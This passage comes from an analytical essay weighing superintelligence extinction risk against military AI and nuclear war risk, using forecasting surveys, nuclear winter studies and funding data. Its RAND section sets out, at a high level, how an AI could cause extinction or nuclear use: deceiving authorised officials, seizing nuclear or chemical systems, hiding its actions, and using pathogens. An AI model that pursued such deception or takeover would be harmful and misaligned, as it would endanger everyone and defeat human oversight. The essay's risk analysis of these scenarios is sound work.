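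The groups probably also used different starting points for their estimates. Forecasters who begin with how often something has happened before will give a low probability of human extinction, which has never happened, while those who begin with how a superintelligence might behave will often give a higher one. Neither starting point is obviously wrong for a technology with no close precedent.

*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that the organisers hoped the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions. In most categories the two groups didn't agree, and few people changed their minds even with money at stake.

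The institute then ran a smaller project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. Even the best question they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or great misery, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI could do such damage.

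So far, the superforecasters have predicted the pace of AI progress less accurately than the specialists. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that later occurred, while specialists gave it 24.6 percent. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' AI figures less weight, but not to adopt the specialists' extinction figure, because a person can foresee that machines will get better at mathematics and still be wrong about whether they will cause human extinction.

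Tiny probabilities are also hard to express. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who gave odds, such as "1 in 10,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. One of the institute's staff thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, since they had firmer opinions or more practice with probability. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their answers by a factor of a thousand.

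### How much of the nuclear risk comes from AI

The closest thing to an estimate of AI's part in nuclear risk comes from a question about policy. Williams and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters how much each of six measures, including an "AI risk assessment", would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The median specialist thought the assessment would cut the risk by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. In absolute terms, the median cuts were 0.5 and 0.04 percentage points, respectively.

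The answers show that most specialists think AI matters, since 78 percent expected the review to reduce the risk and none expected it to increase it. They don't establish that specialists blame AI for at least a fifth of the risk. A review that looked for problems with AI might also find unrelated faults, so some of the expected benefit could come from fixing those. It might also leave most of the AI problems unsolved, in which case AI's share of the risk would be larger than the expected reduction.

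Another part of the survey suggests that false alarms account for only a small share of the risk. The specialists' median estimate was a 1.3 percent chance that by 2030 some state would wrongly conclude that it was under attack and launch nuclear weapons. They thought such a launch would triple the chance of a catastrophe by 2045, from 5 to 15 percent. Multiplying 1.3 percent by 15 percent gives about 0.2 percentage points of the original 5. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions and leaves out false alarms after 2030.) Only some false alarms would involve AI. But AI could also contribute to a nuclear war that involved no false alarm. If the boarding of the Chinese ship had led to a conventional war and then to a deliberate nuclear strike, this calculation would not have included it.

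The specialists were more worried about wars between states than about technical faults. They put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent and thought it would more than double the risk of a catastrophe. By contrast, the median participant wouldn't have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to find, which is one of the ways AI might upset deterrence.

Other sources offer only verbal ratings. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred rated the importance of advances in AI as "medium/high" and of more AI in nuclear command and control as "medium". They called these ratings very quick, rough guesses, and had done most of the work by 2022. According to a newsletter from RAND, an American research organisation, an article by RAND researchers sets out six ways AI could cause a major war and argues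 that AI probably won't cause one.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Estimates of the deaths in a large nuclear war range from tens of millions to more than 5 billion. Most of the difference depends on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet. For that to happen, fires would have to lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would then block sunlight for years and shorten growing seasons, and people far from the war would starve.

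Lili Xia and colleagues modelled famine after nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. In their mildest case, with 100 small weapons and about 5 million tonnes of soot, famine would kill around 250 million. The model assumed that countries stopped trading food. Fewer people would die if trade continued or if people ate grain that now goes to animals.

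Critics doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the effect on the climate was slight. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, and his colleagues replied that the simulated target contained too little fuel. A dense city might produce a firestorm that carries smoke much higher.

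Scientists can't test by experiment how much soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would cool the planet. They have studied wildfires and volcanic eruptions, but cities contain different fuel from forests, and volcanoes cool the planet mostly with sulphur rather than soot. The number of deaths would also depend on the targets. A strike on missile silos in open country would start far fewer city fires than a strike on capitals and ports.

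Uncertainty about nuclear winter was a major reason people in the 2022 tournament disagreed about nuclear extinction. One effective altruist's model of food supplies put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, some 600,000 times lower than the superforecasters' figure. Such a low estimate is of little use unless one is almost certain that the model is right. If there were a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and the true risk in that case were 1 in 100,000 per year, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10 million per year, nearly 17,000 times the model's figure.

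### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

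Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

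Engineered disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, so the AI's main problem would be reaching communities that isolated themselves. The AI might also be able to make the planet uninhabitable by arranging the production of a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

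To succeed by any of these routes, the AI would need to:

- adopt extinction as an objective;
- gain control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- keep operating after society had collapsed, to reach the last survivors.

Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. The study therefore supports the belief that extinction is possible, but gives no basis for deciding how much to worry about it. The first condition may also be too strict. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to kill everyone as a side effect of some other goal, and an AI that covered the planet with factories wouldn't need extinction as an objective.

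*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, points out that the full report is more alarming than the magazine article. The report considers three ways in which AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons and treats two as serious risks: deceiving the people authorised to use them, and taking control of nuclear systems without authorisation. RAND excluded these as extinction threats only because it thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone. On this reading, the study also supports the critics of military AI, who fear that leaders could be deceived and would consider a nuclear war a disaster worth preventing even if some people survived.

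The literature review *Extinction of the human species* treats both nuclear weapons and AI as threats that might end humanity, and says nobody can rule extinction out.

### An invented comparison

The available estimates cover different events and periods, so multiplying them would give a false impression of precision. Invented numbers can still show which assumptions matter most. Every input in the calculations below is invented unless it comes from a named survey.

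Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people. The expected loss is 50 million lives. An AI that kills all 8 billion people has the same expected loss if its probability is

50 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.6%

Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is more likely than that over the same period should rank it above nuclear war. But this compares superintelligence with all nuclear war risk, including the part that has nothing to do with AI. If military AI accounts for only 1 of the 5 percentage points, its expected loss is 10 million lives, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.13 percent.

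The number of deaths in the war matters just as much:

| Deaths in the nuclear war | Break-even with all nuclear war (5%) | Break-even with AI's part (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| 5 billion | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Two people who both put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4 percent, close to the superforecasters' figure, could therefore rank the dangers differently if only one of them accepts the worst models of nuclear winter. That person should rank military AI higher (0.6 percent versus 0.4), while the other should rank superintelligence higher. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' 5 percent would rank superintelligence higher in every row.

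The critics could reasonably object that the comparison leaves out everything short of nuclear war, such as the children killed at Minab and the people who would die in a conventional war between the United States and China. It also leaves out a superintelligence that takes control permanently without killing everyone. Including either omission would change the totals, but the harm from such a takeover would be hard to measure in lives.

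### Counting future generations

All of these figures count only people alive today. Someone who also counts the people who would have been born needs two more numbers, the size of that future and the chance that a nuclear war would destroy it too. The break-even probability of AI extinction is then

*p* = *q*(*D* + *rG*) ÷ (*N* + *G*)

Here *q* is the chance of the nuclear war, *D* the number of deaths in it, *N* the number of people alive today and *G* the number of future lives. The term *r* is the chance that the war would permanently prevent those future lives, for example because the survivors never recovered.

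If *G* is 800 billion, a hundred times the present population, and the survivors of a nuclear war are certain to recover (*r* is zero), the break-even falls from 0.6 percent to about 0.006 percent. The break-even for AI's part of the nuclear risk is about 0.001 percent. Even the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is hundreds of times higher than 0.001 percent.

But if *r* is just 1 percent, the break-even rises again to about 0.06 percent. As *G* grows, the number of deaths in the war matters less, and the break-even approaches *q* multiplied by *r*. With a 5 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance that humanity never recovers, that is 0.5 percent, almost the same as the break-even without counting future generations. So for people who care mostly about the distant future, the chance of recovery matters more than the number of deaths from famine. Ord's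 estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of 100 partly because he thinks humanity would probably survive a nuclear war and recover.

A person can also give future generations some weight without letting them dominate. If each generation is the same size and counts half as much as the one before it, all future generations together count as another 8 billion lives. If recovery is certain, the break-even only halves, to about 0.3 percent. Some philosophers would give future generations no weight, because they think nobody is harmed by never having been born. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, which makes it eight times as bad as a war that kills 1 billion.

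### Estimates without a track record

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about elections because elections are frequent, but no one has a track record of predicting nuclear wars or extinctions. In a 2005 survey, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this barely counts against their estimate, because four times out of five, an event with a 20 percent chance would not happen.

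There is some history from which to estimate nuclear risk. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from few trials, would give a 1 in 83 chance of use in the next year. That estimate covers any use, not only uses that kill millions, and it assumes the risk was the same in 1962 as in 1995. Counting near misses doesn't help much either, because the counts differ widely. Williams and colleagues compared several lists and found that one had 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016, while another had only three cases since 1945 in which leaders had very seriously considered using the weapons.

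Superintelligence has no such history, because it doesn't exist yet. A sceptic might reasonably discount estimates of its danger more heavily, but discounting them isn't the same as treating the risk as zero. Suppose somebody gives a 10 percent chance that the AI researchers' figure of 5 percent is about right, and otherwise thinks the danger is 0.01 percent. Their overall estimate is

(0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 0.01%) ≈ 0.5%

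That is slightly below the 0.6 percent needed to match the risk from all nuclear war in the first comparison, but about four times the 0.13 percent needed to match AI's part of that risk. Even after a heavy discount, superintelligence may therefore be a larger risk than military AI, although it is then a smaller risk than nuclear war as a whole. The discount should apply to AI's part of the nuclear risk too, since no one has a track record of estimating that either.

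People can also agree on the probabilities and still choose differently. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which compares specialists' and skilled forecasters' estimates of nuclear use, quotes an account of the advice President Kennedy received during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hawks wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted to minimize the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, even if the missiles stayed. Someone who reasons like the doves might put superintelligence first because extinction is the worst outcome. But applied strictly, that rule would also put a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction ahead of a nuclear war that was likely next year.

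### How much effort can change

Donors who weigh tractability as well as scale may still choose the smaller risk, and the nuclear survey gives a rare set of figures for what money might do. Participants estimated how much more likely each policy would become if a nonprofit received $500 million to promote it. For the AI risk assessment, the specialists' median rose from 20 to 30 percent. Combined with their view that the policy would cut a 5 percent risk by a fifth, the grant would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by about

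10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%

The superforecasters thought the same grant would raise the chance of the policy being adopted from 9 to 12 percent, and that the policy would cut a 1 percent risk by 7 percent, so the grant would reduce the risk by only about 0.002 percentage points. If the war would kill 1 billion people, the grant would save an expected 1 million lives on the specialists' figures and about 21,000 on the superforecasters'. To save as many expected lives, $500 million spent on controlling superintelligence would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8,000 on the specialists' figures or 1 in 380,000 on the superforecasters'.

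These results are fragile. They come from multiplying medians from different questions. Williams and colleagues advise against using their survey to calculate value for money, partly because it didn't cover wars that kill far more than 10 million people. They also didn't ask what the same money could do about superintelligence. A donor would have to guess whether $500 million could lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000, and people who work on the problem disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to do that.

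When the nuclear specialists ranked the policies they would fund, 52 percent put the AI assessment in their top three, compared with 61 percent for reviews of how a launch could happen by mistake and 70 percent for a secure communications network between leaders. The reviews and the network would also help with errors caused by AI.

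## Whether concern about one risk displaces the other

A donor with $500 million has to choose between superintelligence and nuclear risk, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Critics who call superintelligence a distraction from military AI are claiming that voters, newspapers and legislatures face the same choice, but that doesn't follow from the donor's case.

### What crowding out requires

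Concern about superintelligence can crowd out concern about military AI only if both draw on a supply of money or attention that can't easily grow, such as a foundation's budget or a newspaper's front page. The money or attention spent on superintelligence must also be what would otherwise have gone to military AI. An editor who makes room for a story about extinction might drop one about military chatbots, but might instead drop one about sports.

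The size of the effect is the difference between two amounts, and nobody can observe the first of them:

crowding out = what military AI would have received without the concern about superintelligence − what it did receive

Concern about superintelligence can divert some money from work on the dangers of military AI and still increase the total spent on it. In an invented example, charities spend $5 million a year on this work, including $3 million from donors who took an interest in AI only because they feared extinction. One large foundation rejected the subject but would have given $2 million if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. Without that worry, the total would have been $4 million, so the concern has added $1 million. A rejected grant is therefore not enough to show that the concern reduced total spending, and growth in spending is weak evidence that it didn't, because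 spending might have grown faster without the competition.

In a 2023 essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors made one of the few attempts to explain how concern about one risk could displace concern about another. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. They worried that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from other dangers, including nuclear war. This is plausible, but cues can also have the opposite effect, since someone who reads about one danger of AI may start to notice others.

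Swoboda and colleagues formally set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. In their version, it does so by increasing hype and investment in AI, giving technology executives more say over policy, and turning public debate and legislation towards future systems. They judge most of this unsupported. For example, they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and they point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries while playing the risks down. They do accept that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning biased data out of a training set, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

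One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully. The larger problem is that the present harms the paper discusses are mostly bias, misinformation and privacy violations, and its evidence about those may not apply to armed forces.

Concern about superintelligence could also make military AI more dangerous without taking any attention from it. *Nature* warned in an editorial in 2023 that talk of doomsday would encourage nations to race for AI, including AI weapons. A government that keeps hearing that AI could end the world may well want to have it first. The point about ChatGPT doesn't answer this, because it explains commercial investment, not defence ministries' decisions. But Putin was already saying in 2017, years before the extinction warnings reached the front pages, that the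 leader in AI would rule the world, so at least one government didn't need those warnings to see AI as a source of power.

### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested the claim on individuals. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

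Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. Study 2 had 3,000 people in May, half of them British, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings. Asterisks mark the results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
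| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines changed nothing.

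Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the distraction argument. It just missed significance after the adjustment (0.051 against a threshold of 0.05), and it disappeared three weeks later in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A distraction effect could therefore exist, but it would be small on a ten-point scale. Participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

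This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate every danger 8 out of 10, while an editor can lead with only one story. The participants also answered once, after a few minutes of reading, whereas the extinction warnings of September 2026 were in the news for weeks. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it occurs in agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

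The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, and don't include military AI. Reading about extinction might affect concern about military AI differently. People can easily separate their worries about biased hiring software and superintelligence because the two are so different, and participants' answers about existential and immediate risks did fall into separate groups. But a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be both a present danger and a catastrophe. Someone who has just read about extinction might find such a war more believable, or might worry about it less because they are already worried about another AI catastrophe.

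#### The pool of worry

The distraction argument rests on what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. The psychologist Elke Weber has used it to explain why people might worry less about climate change when the economy gets worse.

The Covid-19 pandemic was an unplanned test, and the pool turned out to be larger than expected. Surveys in Britain found that concern about climate change held up well. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues then separated worry from attention. People posted less about the climate on Twitter as they posted more about the virus, yet those who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about the climate too. (Some of that may only mean that anxious people worry about everything.)

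If AI is similar, people who read about superintelligence may stay just as worried about military AI but spend less time reading or talking about it. That would fit Hoes and Gilardi's results, but the critics would still have a point, since journalists and politicians respond to what people are talking about. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that cites the experiments, accepts that distraction does happen but argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Given the pandemic results, that is a poor assumption to make about newspaper coverage.

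### The press and politics

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Erich Grunewald's analysis of new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants in 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction had made existential risk front-page news. Grunewald worked on AI governance and was closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics.

Most of the evidence suggested that concern about existential risk did not displace concern about other AI risks. Average search interest in "AI ethics" was about one standard deviation higher after the surge in coverage than in the months before it (a standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies). Emily Bender and two other prominent critics gained followers in sudden jumps around the time existential risk was in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and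 lost jobs.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was an exception, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald took this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, but thought an international meeting would naturally focus on dangers that threaten every country, as climate summits do.

One of the search terms, "lethal autonomous weapons", was about military AI, and interest in it was half a standard deviation lower after the surge than before. Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally, and estimated that each rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk changed searches for autonomous weapons by +0.1, with a margin of error from −0.16 to +0.30. On this estimate, something other than interest in existential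 risk probably caused the fall. But the calculation assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted wasn't true. Also, few people who wanted to know about chatbots in military intelligence would have searched for autonomous weapons.

The same dispute has gone on for longer in environmental politics. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but international summits are mostly about climate change. Exposure to outdoor air pollution has nonetheless fallen in richer countries over the past decade, though it has stayed about the same in poorer ones. The improvement in richer countries doesn't rule out distraction, because the air might have become cleaner still if climate change had received less attention.

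Politicians have not always put distant dangers ahead of present ones. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In Congress, military AI and broader AI risks can go through different committees. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a think tank, Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced a bill that would ban the use of AI to launch a nuclear weapon. She sits on the Armed Services Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who has proposed a national AI framework that includes risk assessments by companies, sits on the Commerce Committee. A hearing in one committee doesn't take time from the other, though the two bills could still compete for time on the Senate floor.

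#### The ship and the extinction warnings

Nobody appears to have published a count of the coverage that the ship incident and the extinction warnings received in September 2026. Biddle is probably right that the warnings received more, but that doesn't show that they took coverage away from the incident.

Coxon and Hubinger spoke under their own names, while the ship story relied on anonymous sources, so reporters would have had more to write about the warnings even with unlimited space. The warnings may also have brought the ship story more attention, since AFP covered both in one article and several critics built their columns on the contrast between them.

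The most useful count would compare coverage of the ship with coverage of an earlier, similarly serious military blunder that became public when nobody was talking about extinction. If the earlier blunder received far more coverage, the critics would have some evidence. It would also help to know whether the outlets that gave the most space to Coxon gave the least to the ship. If the same outlets covered both heavily, they were probably more interested in AI than other outlets were.

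### The fall in nuclear philanthropy

Funding is the best place to look for crowding out, because a grant-maker's budget is limited. Todd (2024), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* that private funding for nuclear security fell from $50 million to $30 million a year when the MacArthur Foundation, its largest donor, left the field. AI safety was by then receiving hundreds of millions of dollars a year from philanthropists.

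The $50 million is only a rough figure. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, gave an average of about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur provided about $15 million between 2014 and 2020. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* cites two other estimates, in which MacArthur gave 54 percent of $51.9 million (about $28 million) or 45 percent of $81 million (about $36 million). Part of the difference may come from large multi-year grants, which can make giving look high in one year and low in the next.

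*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question posed to forecasters, lists yearly totals from a public database of grants:

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

By these figures, funding had fallen 60 percent from its 2018 peak before MacArthur announced its withdrawal. Todd dates the withdrawal to 2020, but the foundation announced it in the summer of 2021 and promised $30 million in final grants over about three years. The figures for 2020 and 2021 may be too low if some foundations had not yet reported all their grants. Funding did fall, but the size and timing of the fall are uncertain, and MacArthur's departure doesn't explain all of it.

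Philanthropic spending is also tiny compared with government spending. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports a campaign group's estimate that the nuclear states spent $118.8 billion on their weapons that year, about 4,000 times Todd's figure of $30 million. Very little of that money pays for questioning the arsenals. A reader of Todd's article estimated that the world spends about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, which would make philanthropy just over 1 percent of the total. Todd replied that philanthropists pay for things governments won't, such as lobbying against a government's own policy. Toma similarly wrote that someone outside government has to act as a check on it.

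#### Newer figures

Funding has recovered a little since Todd wrote. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025), a foundation that has long funded nuclear work, announced a consortium of donors with up to $10.2 million to spend over two years. A Carnegie programme officer told Axios that emerging technologies were complicating the nuclear threat (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

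The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers announced its first grants in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications, that will share $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals alone totalled more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8 percent of that amount. On the same day as the consortium's announcement, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) announced awards to 20 organisations.

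These announcements don't provide a new total for the field, and there seems to be no reliable recent total for AI safety either. Singer, in AI Frontiers, puts funding for the study of existential risks from AI at "multiple billions of dollars", but gives no period or breakdown. If Todd's figure of "hundreds of millions" a year is about right, funding would reach that sum over several years. AI safety almost certainly receives several times as much philanthropic money as nuclear security.

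### Did AI safety take the money?

As far as anyone has shown, MacArthur's departure had little to do with AI safety. The foundation had made what it called a "big bet" on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which are used to make bombs. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which made that aim much harder. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) says that the board no longer thought it realistic to halt production of these materials and eliminate them by 2025. A commenter on Todd's article blamed internal politics and changing priorities more than poor results, and neither account mentions superintelligence.

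Foundations were leaving international security long before AI safety had any money. Persbo and Seyle cite a count in which 75 foundations made grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Some donors thought arms control had stalled, and after the Cold War others turned to terrorism and civil wars. AI safety could have added to the decline later, but something else must have started it in the 1980s.

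The critics have a better case when they ask why nobody replaced MacArthur. Toma had expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on catastrophic risks, planned to give around $10 million. Todd says that money was to come from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund collapsed along with FTX in November 2022, and in 2023 the experienced staff Longview had hired to run its nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give away.

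Open Philanthropy, the largest donor linked to effective altruism, could have stepped in, but it raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. In this case AI safety and nuclear security did compete for one budget, and nuclear security lost. Todd didn't think this was obviously a mistake, because he wasn't sure that nuclear work did more good per dollar. A critic who ranks the nuclear danger higher can reasonably disagree.

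It is harder to say what Open Philanthropy would have done if nobody had feared superintelligence. Some of the money it spent on AI safety might have gone to nuclear security, but it might instead have gone to biosecurity, farm animals or malaria. People at the foundation might also have paid less attention to global catastrophes in general, because fear of AI is one reason effective altruists came to care about them.

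The Future Fund's history suggests that whether causes compete for money depends on whether budgets are growing. While the FTX fortune lasted, the fund could plan to pay for both AI safety and nuclear security, and in mid-2022 donors worried about existential risk were planning to put new money into the nuclear field. Once the fortune was gone, the remaining donors had to decide what to drop, and in 2023 nuclear security lost out to AI safety.

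AI safety's donors could have afforded to replace the lost money. If AI safety received $200 million a year (an invented figure within Todd's range), replacing the whole $20 million that Todd says was lost would have taken a tenth of that. The $3 million a year that Todd suggested for Longview's nuclear programme would have taken 1.5 percent. So donors who feared superintelligence chose not to fill the gap, and they are responsible for that choice. But most of the lost money had come from another funder, who left for other reasons. On this evidence, AI safety mostly failed to replace the money rather than taking it.

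AI safety may also have gained people from the nuclear field, since AI organisations had money to hire them. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" after MacArthur left, and Todd wrote that people with decades of experience would be unable to find jobs. Such moves would be crowding out if better salaries drew people away from jobs they could have kept, but not if they had already lost their jobs because the nuclear field could no longer pay them. Career records could show which happened, but neither Toma nor Todd supplies any.

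### Safety funders who pay for nuclear work

Some of the organisations most worried about superintelligence have also funded research on AI and nuclear weapons. Singer lists ten funders, including Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The others include the US Departments of Defense and Energy, MacArthur and Carnegie. Singer says the projects have received millions of dollars but doesn't say how much each funder gave.

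The Future of Life Institute is the hardest case for the critics to explain, because it published the 2023 pause letter and also funded work on nuclear war. In 2022 it announced a $3 million programme of grants on the effects of nuclear war. It then gave $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) records another $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information control and military systems. All of these grants came before the ship incident, so the institute can't have made them in response to the criticism that followed.

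Only part of this money was for military AI. The Federation's project produced work on six subjects, including nuclear command and control, nuclear risk more broadly, and military integration. If the Federation divided the $1.5 million evenly, those three received about $750,000, or $500,000 a year. That is a small sum for AI safety, but it equals nearly 2 percent of Todd's estimate of all nuclear philanthropy.

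The money brought together people who rarely meet. In February 2026 the project held a roundtable in Washington for more than 60 people from government, the AI industry, universities and charities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records participants' complaint that policymakers didn't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers didn't understand how nuclear forces make decisions in a crisis. One panelist argued that slow diplomatic channels can be useful in a crisis because the delay gives both sides time to calm down. A donor concerned only about superintelligence would have had little reason to fund a discussion of these problems.

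Singer thinks the funding doesn't help much because it goes to the wrong problem. By his account, researchers and policymakers focus so much on the idea of an AI launching the missiles that they neglect the ways AI could lead people to launch them. If he is right, concern about one risk is displacing concern about another within the study of AI and nuclear war. People who fear superintelligence may be partly to blame, since a machine that takes the decision away from people is close to what they already fear. But the Federation's project doesn't fit his description very well. Its participants discussed eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from maintenance to planning, and automated launch was only the extreme end of one of them.

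Donors with ties to effective altruism also fund nuclear work unrelated to AI. Longview supports ten of the consortium's 12 projects, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, supports another. The projects include a study of whether inspectors could verify the ban on nuclear weapons in space, and an estimate of the size of China's nuclear programme. None of the project titles mentions AI, and only one mentions emerging technologies, that of a University of Pennsylvania project that will receive $385,000, or 7 percent of the total.

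Traditional nuclear donors pay for related work too. Carnegie gave $500,000 for a study of whether new technologies could track mobile missile launchers and submarines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025). In a field this small, grants of that size can change what people study. An analyst who used to work on treaties may find it easier to get a grant by adding AI to the proposal. Concern about AI could then take effort away from older nuclear problems, such as the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The consortium's first round shows little sign of this, but 12 grants are too few to rule it out.

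## What laws, talks and safety institutions cover

Most safety reports, laws and company policies have a written scope, so anyone can check the criticism that "AI safety" leaves out the armed forces. Those scopes do exclude a lot of military AI. But governments wrote many of these exclusions themselves to preserve their own freedom to act, and their promises about AI and nuclear weapons have a similar gap.

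### Safety reports and institutes

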